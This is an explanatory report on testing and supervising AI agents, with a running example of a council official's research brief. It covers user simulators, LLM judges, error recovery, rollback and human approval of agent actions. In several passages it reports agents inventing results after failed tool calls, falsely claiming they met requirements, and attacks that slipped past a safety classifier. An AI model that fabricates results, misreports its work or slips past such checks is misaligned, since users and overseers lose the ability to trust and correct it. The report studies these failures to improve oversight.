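In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference between two agents could therefore come entirely from the choice of simulator.

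They then had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded in 31% of attempts with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded in only 39%. Part of the difference between the simulated and human results is chance, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty accurately. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task will then look easier, on average, when tested again.

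The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulations predicted its performance less accurately for the first group. An average over one simulated population can hide such a difference.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the larger study, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It looked better with most of the general-purpose simulators than it did with people.

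The simulated customers gave more complete information than real people, were more polite and complained less when something went wrong. Very short messages made up 29% of what people sent, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. An agent tested on such users rarely has to handle brief corrections, such as an official writing "not what I meant".

More realistic simulation is possible but difficult. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators trained on real users' messages. Assistants scored substantially lower when tested with them. But four specialised simulators in the 31-model comparison made the agent look worse than it did with real people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had found, it matched people better on some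 features but less well overall.

They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same. Both studies concern customer service and had people play assigned roles. Neither shows how large the gap is for research briefs.

### Testing whether agents ask useful questions

A research agent can also ask for guidance before it delivers anything. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IDRBench* with seven models from 2025 on 100 research tasks. They shortened detailed requests by 10% to 90% so the agent had something to ask about. Each agent worked once alone and once with the chance to ask questions up to five times: once while planning, three times while researching and once before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user, guided by a reference report the agent couldn't see.

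The final score averaged five measures of how closely the agent's report matched the reference report. Asking questions raised this score by 6.39 points on average. The report improved in 74.4% of cases and got worse in 19.9%.

| Model | Score alone | Score with questions | Cost per report alone | Cost per report with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | $0.47 | $0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | $0.99 | $2.22 |
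| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | $0.02 | $0.03 |

Llama gained the most but still had the lowest score, which is a good reason to report the final score as well as the gain. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.1 only when both could ask questions, so a test that didn't allow questions would have ranked the two models differently, though only by a narrow margin.

IDRBench measures whether the agent wrote the report the user had in mind. Feng and colleagues say that factual accuracy and citations need separate checks. For example, a brief that says "injuries fell by 35%" would closely match a reference that says "injuries inside the zones fell by 35%", even though it leaves out where they fell. The test also ends with the first complete report, so it can't show whether an agent makes a good report worse when revising it.

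### What model judges miss

People can't read thousands of briefs, so most of these tests use language models as judges. Their scores often depend on how a conversation reads. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent higher overall than the people who had talked to it did, by 18% of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users a higher quality score than the reference dialogues (0.85 against 0.77), partly because the judge's instructions favoured longer conversations.

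Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted faults in simulated users to find out what such scores miss. They took real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as websites and games, and restarted them with a simulated user in place of the person. Then they repeated each session with one of ten faults in the simulated user, such as a changed goal, missing requirements or an instruction to approve broken work. A good scoring method should give the faulty versions lower scores.

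Three published sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults. All three missed a simulated user who favoured one agent, even though this bias changed the ranking of the agents. When the simulated users approved broken work, the best measure in one set, VISTA, scored them above the normal users in about 99% of comparisons. A user who accepts everything may look very consistent.

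The missing requirements are the closest parallel to the official's missing words. The best measure in each of the three sets rated the user with all the requirements as better in only 50% to 53% of session pairs, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then had a judge list the real user's explicit requirements and check them one by one, which raised the figure to 60%. Even this judge missed a lot, although not every pair differed much, because some requirements also appeared in the opening message, which stayed the same.

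The new set of measures detected all ten faults, but this result needs some caution. The team that developed the measures also designed the faults, and a small but reliable drop in any one measure was enough to count as detection. When only half of a group of simulated users approved broken work, the new measures of group behaviour did no better than chance at telling that group from a normal one.

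Automatic checks without a judge can also be wrong. Of the τ-bench conversations that the program marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, people considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from faulty tasks, and some arises because the customer's view and the state of the database are different measures of success. Averaging the human and automatic results into one score would hide the disagreement.

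### A test plan for the official's brief

To check whether a new version of the agent is ready for the official, a developer could start with 20 briefs on different policy questions, each with a saved collection of documents. The collection for low-traffic zones would include the study of 113 schemes, the Oxford article and the misleading paper on low-emission zones. Before any agent runs, a person who has read the sources lists the essential claims with their limits, such as "35% fewer injuries inside the zones" and "no clear change on the boundary roads".

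Each agent then writes every brief ten times for each of three simulated users and revises each draft over four rounds. The first user makes requests like the official's, worded to fit the draft. The second writes short, vague comments. The third wants a stronger case for the scheme and asks for shorter caveats. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) goes further and searches automatically for users who are difficult but still pursue the original goal. None of the simulated users should see the list of essential claims, because a real official doesn't have one.

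This produces 600 runs and 3,000 versions of the briefs for each agent. At the IDRBench prices for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would cost about $1,800 to $6,700.

After each round of feedback, the test records whether the agent made the requested change and whether everything else that was correct is still correct. A program can compare numbers and citations between versions. A judge that has not seen the conversation should check the wording one claim at a time, using the old sentence, the new sentence and the source passage.

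The judge needs a test too. The developer could remove a limit such as "inside the zones" from 50 correct sentences and mix them with 50 intact ones. Suppose the judge catches 25 of the damaged sentences and wrongly flags one of the intact ones. If it later reports damage in 10% of claims, the real share is about

(0.10 − 0.02) ÷ (0.50 − 0.02) = 17%

This assumes that real damage is as hard to spot as planted damage, so a person should also check a sample of claims, including some that the judge marked as unchanged.

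If the new version does well, real officials can repeat five of the briefs to see whether it still beats the old one. A live trial can follow, with officials assigned at random and a small group kept on the old version for six months. Each month, someone compares a random sample of delivered briefs with their sources, because the agent's omissions won't show up in officials' ratings.

Evaluators should score satisfaction and accuracy separately at every stage. Suppose the new version raises average satisfaction from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, but the share of runs in which every essential claim is correct after round four falls from 90% to 80%. If all the briefs are equally hard, the chance that eight officials in a row receive a correct brief falls from 43% to 17%. The developer shouldn't release that version, even though its satisfaction score is higher.

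## When to let the agent continue, interrupt it or undo its work

Tests before release can't remove every error, so a system also needs a way to respond to errors during a run. Suppose that at step 12 a checking program flags the agent's note "113 London schemes cut road injuries by 35%" because the note omits where injuries decreased. The system has five options.

| Response | In the official's run | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
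|---|---|---|
| Wait | The agent continues and may reread the paper later | Later steps build on the error, as the estimate of 350 avoided injuries did |
| Give guidance | A message tells the agent to check which streets the figure covers | A false alarm can push a correct run off course |
| Ask the user | The agent asks whether the official needs a figure for the zones or the whole city | Work stops until the official replies, and the official may not know |
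| Restore an earlier state | The system returns the agent to the step before it wrote the note | The agent loses correct work and may repeat the mistake |
| Stop | The agent ends the run and reports the problem | The official gets no brief, although a small repair might have been enough |

Waiting is the cheapest option if the agent would have repaired the error anyway.

### How often agents repair their own errors

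In October, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured self-recovery with ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, and an agent built on GPT-5 did web tasks. Two language models labelled the errors and repairs independently, and three researchers checked every label.

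The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Successful repairs took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78. Repair rates in desktop tasks also varied by model, from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The web figure may be low partly because those records lack the original screenshots, so there was less evidence that an error was gone. Either rate could also be too high for a research brief, where errors may be harder to notice. An agent that types a departure airport into the browser's address bar can see its mistake on the next screen, but a note with three missing words looks normal.

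The agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. These figures don't show whether partial repair helps, because a partly repaired run must have had at least two errors, whereas a run without repairs may have had a single harmless one. Hard tasks could also cause both unrepaired errors and failure.

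After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. Another possible reason is that some types of error are easy to repair every time.

### Predicting which errors will last

If agents repair about half of their errors without help, a system should save its interruptions for the rest. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that tries to identify them when they occur:

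1. It takes the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. These include the agent's written reasoning and any screenshots.
2. Several classifiers, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, score how likely the error is to last. A language model separately gives a yes-or-no verdict.
3. A formula combines the scores with the verdict. The verdict changes how much weight each classifier gets, and the formula also adjusts for the model that runs the agent.

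The table shows the results for 238 errors from desktop tasks that ReCoF had not seen in training.

| Agent's model | Lasting errors caught by the language model alone | Lasting errors caught by ReCoF | Share of ReCoF's warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 59% | 71% |

ReCoF received the location of each error, so these figures don't reflect how hard it is to notice the error. Duan and colleagues also didn't test any intervention. An agent that can't repair an error alone may not be able to repair it after a warning either, and a warning can do harm.

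### What a wrong interruption costs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that interrupting agents could make them perform much worse, even when a good predictor of failure triggered the interruptions. The predictor was a small language model that scored 0.94 on unseen tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted that a run would fail, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

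MiniMax-M2.1, an open-weight model, answered 64% of the questions in one set without interruptions and 35% to 39% with them. GLM-4.7 answered 70% without interruptions and lost at most 4 points with them. The predictor's quality therefore mattered less than how each agent reacted to interruptions.

Interruptions raise the success rate only if they rescue more runs than they spoil:

share of runs that would fail × chance of rescue > share that would succeed × chance of spoiling

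In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interruptions turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and about 56% of the successful runs into failures. As a share of all runs, they gained 10.7% (0.89 × 0.12) and lost 6.2% (0.11 × 0.56). If the agent had failed only half the time, interruptions with the same effects would have gained 6% and lost 28%. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

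Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded right away. After one early interruption, an agent often dropped a correct answer and began searching unnecessarily, which led to more interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not interrupting the first steps and running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate the rates in the formula.

They also calculated that using a perfect predictor to interrupt only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the question set by 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish each question twice and always choosing the better answer would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. For the official's brief, the second method would need a judge that can recognise the better brief. These tests used three open-weight models, simple interruptions and runs of at most 15 actions, so better guidance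 in a longer run might do less harm.

### How a message reaches the agent

The same information may or may not help an agent, depending on where it appears. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this on failed tool calls with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response to a failed call depends on the fault. If a server is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat its request. If the agent left a required field empty, it should fill in the field and try again. If a website refuses access, the agent should stop and tell the user.

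Agent programs normally leave the error in the tool's output. When the error was left there, five of the first six models tested retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. The same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors when the system deleted the failed call and described it in a note added to the user's message. A sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped five of the six models, even in the tool's output.

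Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect in two Llama models, which no longer stopped after a permanent error. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| What Llama-3.3-70B saw after a permanent error | How often it stopped |
|---|---|
| The error in the tool's output | 95% |
| The failed call deleted, with a note and guidance added to the earlier user message | 2% |
| The failed call kept, with the same note and guidance in a new user message | 100% |

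With the failed call deleted, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note was strengthened to an order not to call any tool again, but it stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call. Excluding these two models, the last two designs in the table differed by at most 0.2 points on average.

Woo and colleagues then built the third design into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberately broken tools, the change raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another test.

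The result closest to the official's brief came from a test in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new messages, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. Without them, it made up a result in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. A research agent that can't open a paper could similarly make up its contents.

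The guidance specified what the models should do, so these experiments measure how well models follow guidance, not how well they diagnose faults. The software identified the correct guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors, and wrong guidance could do harm, for example by making an agent retry a payment and pay twice.

### How often to review

No message appears when an agent drops the words "inside the zones", so the system has to check for such errors. To calculate how often, suppose a review happens every k steps and takes as much work as C steps. Errors arise at rate e per step, and each review finds an existing error with probability d. When a review finds an error, the agent redoes every step since the error occurred.

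Reviews then cost C/k per step. An error arises on average halfway between two reviews, so k/2 steps pass before the first review that could find it. Finding it takes 1/d reviews on average, which adds (1/d − 1) × k steps. Adding the two delays gives k × (1/d − 1/2), so

cost per step = C/k + e × k × (1/d − 1/2)

The cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

k = √(C ÷ (e × (1/d − 1/2)))

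With C = 4 and e = 0.02, it is best to review every 20 steps if reviews catch every error, and about every 12 if they catch half. The table shows the number of extra steps per step of work.

| Steps between reviews | Cost if reviews catch every error | Cost if reviews catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

The exact spacing matters little near the best value, but long gaps are expensive when reviews are unreliable.

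The formula assumes that errors arise at a constant rate, that all work after an error is wasted, and that reviews never raise false alarms. It counts some lost steps twice when two errors overlap. It also assumes that every review is equally likely to find an error, even if earlier reviews missed it. In practice, a reviewer that overlooks the missing words once may overlook them every time, and then more frequent reviews don't help. If the reviewer is a person, d depends on how well people perform reviews.

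*Self-recovery* makes frequent reviews less useful. Suppose the agent repairs 54.8% of its errors, the overall share in the desktop tasks, and that all these repairs are quick. Reviews are then needed only for the other 45.2%, which lowers e from 0.02 to about 0.009 and raises the best spacing with perfect reviews from 20 steps to about 30. At the web tasks' rate of self-recovery, the best spacing is about 24 steps. Slow repairs would make both figures somewhat smaller. If the agent repaired every error in an average of 3.3 steps, errors would add only 0.02 × 3.3 = 0.07 steps per step of work, and regular reviews would take more work than they saved.

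*Irreversible actions* need a review beforehand, regardless of the regular review schedule. Suppose the agent is about to email the brief to the committee. There is a 2% chance that the brief contains a serious error, and sending it with such an error would do as much harm as losing 1,000 steps of work. A review that catches half of these errors saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 steps on average and takes the equivalent of four. A review just after the email would prevent almost none of that harm.

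The spacing between reviews can also vary during a run. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviewed the agent every four to eight steps, sooner if the run looked doubtful, and the agent could also request a review. On simulated science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.8% of the time with this variable spacing and 69.0% with fixed spacing. But when the agent couldn't request reviews, fixed spacing did slightly better (74.5% against 72.3%), so the case for variable spacing is still weak.

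### What a saved version has to contain

If a review finds an error, the system may be able to return to a version saved before the error. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents that work on files. Before each model decision, it saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and files. An agent that is stuck chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

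In one task, an agent had repaired a software library and had to list a collection of image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it was meant to preserve. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Under three different methods, the task ended differently:

- An agent that simply continued made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
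- An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost the finished repair. After 26 restarts, it had met eight.
- An agent with AgentRewind returned to the step just before the listing, kept the repair, used the right setting and met all ten.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which were necessary. GPT-5.4 did the same 82 engineering tasks each time.

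| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. If only the context is rolled back, the agent resumes work on files that no longer match its context. Without the note, it is likely to repeat its mistake. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their science tasks, where DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 69.4% of the time with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both.

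Notes can also become false when the system restores an earlier state. Suppose the official's agent returns to a draft it saved before adding the paragraph on boundary roads. The note "the study found no clear change on boundary roads" is still true, but "the brief already covers boundary roads" is now false. Yu and colleagues therefore keep facts about the environment and a history of past attempts, but take the current state only from the restored checkpoint.

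These gains may not carry over fully to research. In Zhuang and colleagues' main test, a program checked each submission against a list of requirements and told the agent the first one it had failed, but nobody gives the official's agent such a list.

### When the faulty plan comes back too

Restoring an earlier state removes an error only if the error's cause arose after that state. Suppose the official's agent wrote "find the overall percentage fall in injuries" in its plan at step 1, then left "inside the zones" out of its note at step 12. If the system goes back to step 11, the plan is unchanged, so the agent will again read the paper for one overall figure and will probably write the same note.

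If the agent has a 90% chance of repeating the mistake each time, the note still has a 73% chance (0.9³) of being wrong after three restorations. Changing the plan to "find the change in injuries inside the zones and on the roads around them" could lower that chance after a single restoration. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

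Yu and colleagues try to avoid it by choosing the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. In this example, that means going back to before step 1, which would discard 11 steps of reading. It would take less work to correct the plan, keep the pages the agent has already found and redo only the notes that depended on the old plan.

### Undoing edits to a brief

A brief rarely needs a full rollback, because most of each version is usually sound. The system can instead save every version and limit each revision to the passages that need to change. For the official's question about boundary roads, the agent would list the headline and the results paragraph as the passages to change, and a program would reject changes anywhere else. Similar edit plans nearly halved the break rate in MR DRE, though they relied on an instruction instead of a program.

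The program then compares the new version with the previous one and lists every number, citation and sentence that disappeared. If a correct passage is missing, the system copies it back from the saved version without undoing the rest of the revision.

Narrow edits can leave related errors in place. Correcting only the headline, for example, would leave the estimate of 350 avoided injuries unchanged. The agent needs a record of which claims depend on others, so that it also rechecks the estimate when the 35% figure changes.

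### Actions outside the agent's workspace

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always restore the agent's context but can only partly restore the outside world. For example, AgentRewind can bring back a deleted file in its workspace but can't undo a request to another website.

For such actions, a system can compensate by taking a new action to offset the earlier one. The idea comes from databases. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps, each with its own compensating step, and called this design a saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares the compensating steps when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

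Suppose the official's agent has reserved a slot at a committee meeting, uploaded the brief to the council's website and emailed the link to the members. If the brief turns out to be wrong, the agent would email a correction, then take the brief down, then cancel the slot. Cancelling the slot fully reverses the reservation, but the correction only limits the damage, because some members may already have read the brief and passed on the figure.

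The record of external actions must stay outside the checkpoint. If the system restores the agent to a point before it sent an email, the agent's context no longer shows that it sent one, and it may send the email again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns of such duplicated actions and recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If a record turns out to be false, the actions that need compensation can then be traced directly from it. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any form of rollback.

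*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. Under this scheme, the agent could reserve the slot on its own, but it would save the email as a draft and show the official the recipients, the brief and the changes since the last approved version. Waiting for permission might delay the email by an hour, but a correction to a mistaken email would be too late if it arrived after the vote.

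## What human supervisors catch and miss

An agent that asks permission before emailing a brief is safer only if the official who reviews it notices what is wrong with the brief. The official may glance at it an hour before the committee meets and approve it because it looks sensible. Evaluations of human oversight therefore have to measure what people catch, not just whether they had a chance to object.

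### Five ways to supervise an agent

Before a run, the official can set limits, such as "use published studies only" or "never email anyone". During the run, the official can approve or refuse individual actions, watch the agent's progress, or steer it by changing its instructions. Afterwards, the official can check the brief against its sources and the record of the agent's steps.

| Form of oversight | Knowledge | Visibility | Authority | Time |
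|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Where agents tend to go wrong | The available settings and what they do | To restrict sources, tools and recipients | Some thought before the run |
| Approving actions | What the action will change | The exact email, its recipients and the brief | To refuse or propose an alternative | A few moments at every request |
| Watching | What a sound run looks like | Current searches, notes and source passages | To pause the run | As long as the run lasts |
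| Steering | Which direction would be better | Progress so far and the remaining plan | To change the plan without starting again | Enough to understand the run before it moves on |
| Auditing | How the evidence should have been used | The brief, its sources and the record of steps | To reject the brief or order a new run | Possibly hours, before anyone relies on the brief |

The burden of approving actions is easy to underestimate because each request takes so little time. An official who spends 20 seconds on each of an agent's 60 requests loses 20 minutes and is interrupted 60 times.

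### What people approve

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a dangerous permission request, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

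Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews each action in place of the user and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic reports the totals and the figures for both kinds of disagreement between tester and classifier. The figures for the cases where they agreed can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
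|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests accumulate, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

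Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, may explain some of the approvals. Some testers may also have approved commands out of indifference, because the projects were not their own. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often auto mode would have blocked safe ones. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product, making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August. A replication by independent researchers, with people working on their own code, would be more convincing.

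Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted attacks in coding runs, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

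Users paid more attention to plans than to individual requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them and 3% of the requests. A plan usually appears once and concerns what the user wants, whereas a command may be one of dozens and require technical knowledge to judge.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users avoided the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

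Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how this changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is the agent's work from the moment it starts until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

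Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners, but they still let about 91% of turns finish without interruption.

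The figures don't show which view is right, because nobody counted the errors users missed. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. People who dislike unsupervised agents may also stop using the product long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

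Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, the share with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. All these figures come from one company's customers, mostly programmers, and rely on a language model's classifications.

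### Checking an agent's finished work

An official who returns to a finished brief has more time than someone facing an approval prompt. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of people reviewing finished work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, every action, summaries and screenshots.

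In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure. Participants found the agent's records long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

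The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished runs:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- *Citation* explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots.
- *Specification* listed the task's requirements, ticked off those the agent had met, and stated its assumptions.

Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. They did different tasks with each design, so the ranking is tentative. They also took longest with the specification, about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for the others.

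People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of how the agent produced the official's brief would hide the error in the same way. The steps (search for studies, open the London paper, extract the effect, write the brief) are sensible, but the agent made its error when extracting the effect.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to highlighted passages in the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from an agent running on GPT-5. They judged four with the existing display and four with the new interface. They could browse the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

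The counts in the table follow from the study's published percentages and averages.

| | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

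People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface than with the existing display, but they did not find more errors. They made two more correct judgements with the new interface, both about right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the existing display. When people missed an error with the new interface, they were more confident that the answer was right.

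With so few participants, even these differences are uncertain. The time saving was 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower. The rise in misplaced confidence was 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The green ticks may have reassured participants too much. The researchers had placed them by hand according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Because they could use the web with either display, many did the task themselves, which may have made accuracy similar across the two displays.

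The official would face the same problem with a checklist. The item "Reports the effect on injuries" would get a green tick and a link to the correct paper, which does give the 35% figure. A listed assumption such as "the 35% applies to all roads" would expose the error, but only if whoever wrote the list had recognised it as an assumption.

### Steering research while it runs

Auditing finds an error only after the agent has built the whole brief on it. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a deep research agent that users can redirect during the run. They first interviewed eight frequent users of existing tools. One said he could see the research drifting from what he had wanted but could "only watch helplessly".

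The new system shows the run in three linked views: a chat-style log of actions, a diagram of which action drew on which, and the full text of every source and note. The user can stop the agent at any time, quote a passage and give new instructions. They can also select a sentence and have a separate agent trace it back through the notes to its source.

In the paper's example, a recruiter wants a list of Chinese founders in one intake of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. She sees the agent searching at random, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later, many of the company pages return "not found" errors. She compares the names with the list, finds that the agent invented them and tells it to follow the list strictly. Her first correction relies on her knowledge of recruiting. She can make the second because the invented names produce visible errors, whereas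 the missing words "inside the zones" would not produce any.

Fifteen frequent users of deep research tools then tried the system on an assigned task and one of their own. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.8 for how clear it made the process, 4.4 for how flexibly they could steer it and 4.5 for satisfaction with the results. Some wanted finer control, such as being able to delete particular items from the agent's context. One participant, who was looking for jobs, traced a promising result to a little-known forum and found more leads there.

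These ratings show that people liked steering, but not that it made their reports more accurate. The study had no comparison group and didn't count the errors that users caught or missed. One participant said that trust built up during the collaboration made him confident that the report was truthful, but in the Microsoft study confidence rose without an increase in the number of errors found. The system also got competitive scores on two sets of test questions, but it answered those without a user, so the scores don't show whether steering improves accuracy.

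IDRBench gives better evidence that guidance during a run helps, because it compared the same agents with and without the chance to ask questions. However, its users were simulated.

### The argument of *The Oversight Fallacy*

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, that developers are making a mistake if they rely on people for safety when people miss so much. They argue that developers and policymakers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them what they need to act as one.

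They argue that a user who gives an agent a goal and lets it choose how to pursue it is delegating judgement as well as work. The agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan or the plan into actions. To intervene in time, the user has to know the agent's limits, see what it is doing and have real control over it.

According to Passi and Singh, developers mostly offer pause buttons and approval prompts rather than a usable account of the agent's work, partly because these controls are easier to build. The user can then stop the agent but can't tell when to do so, and may still take the blame if something goes wrong. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

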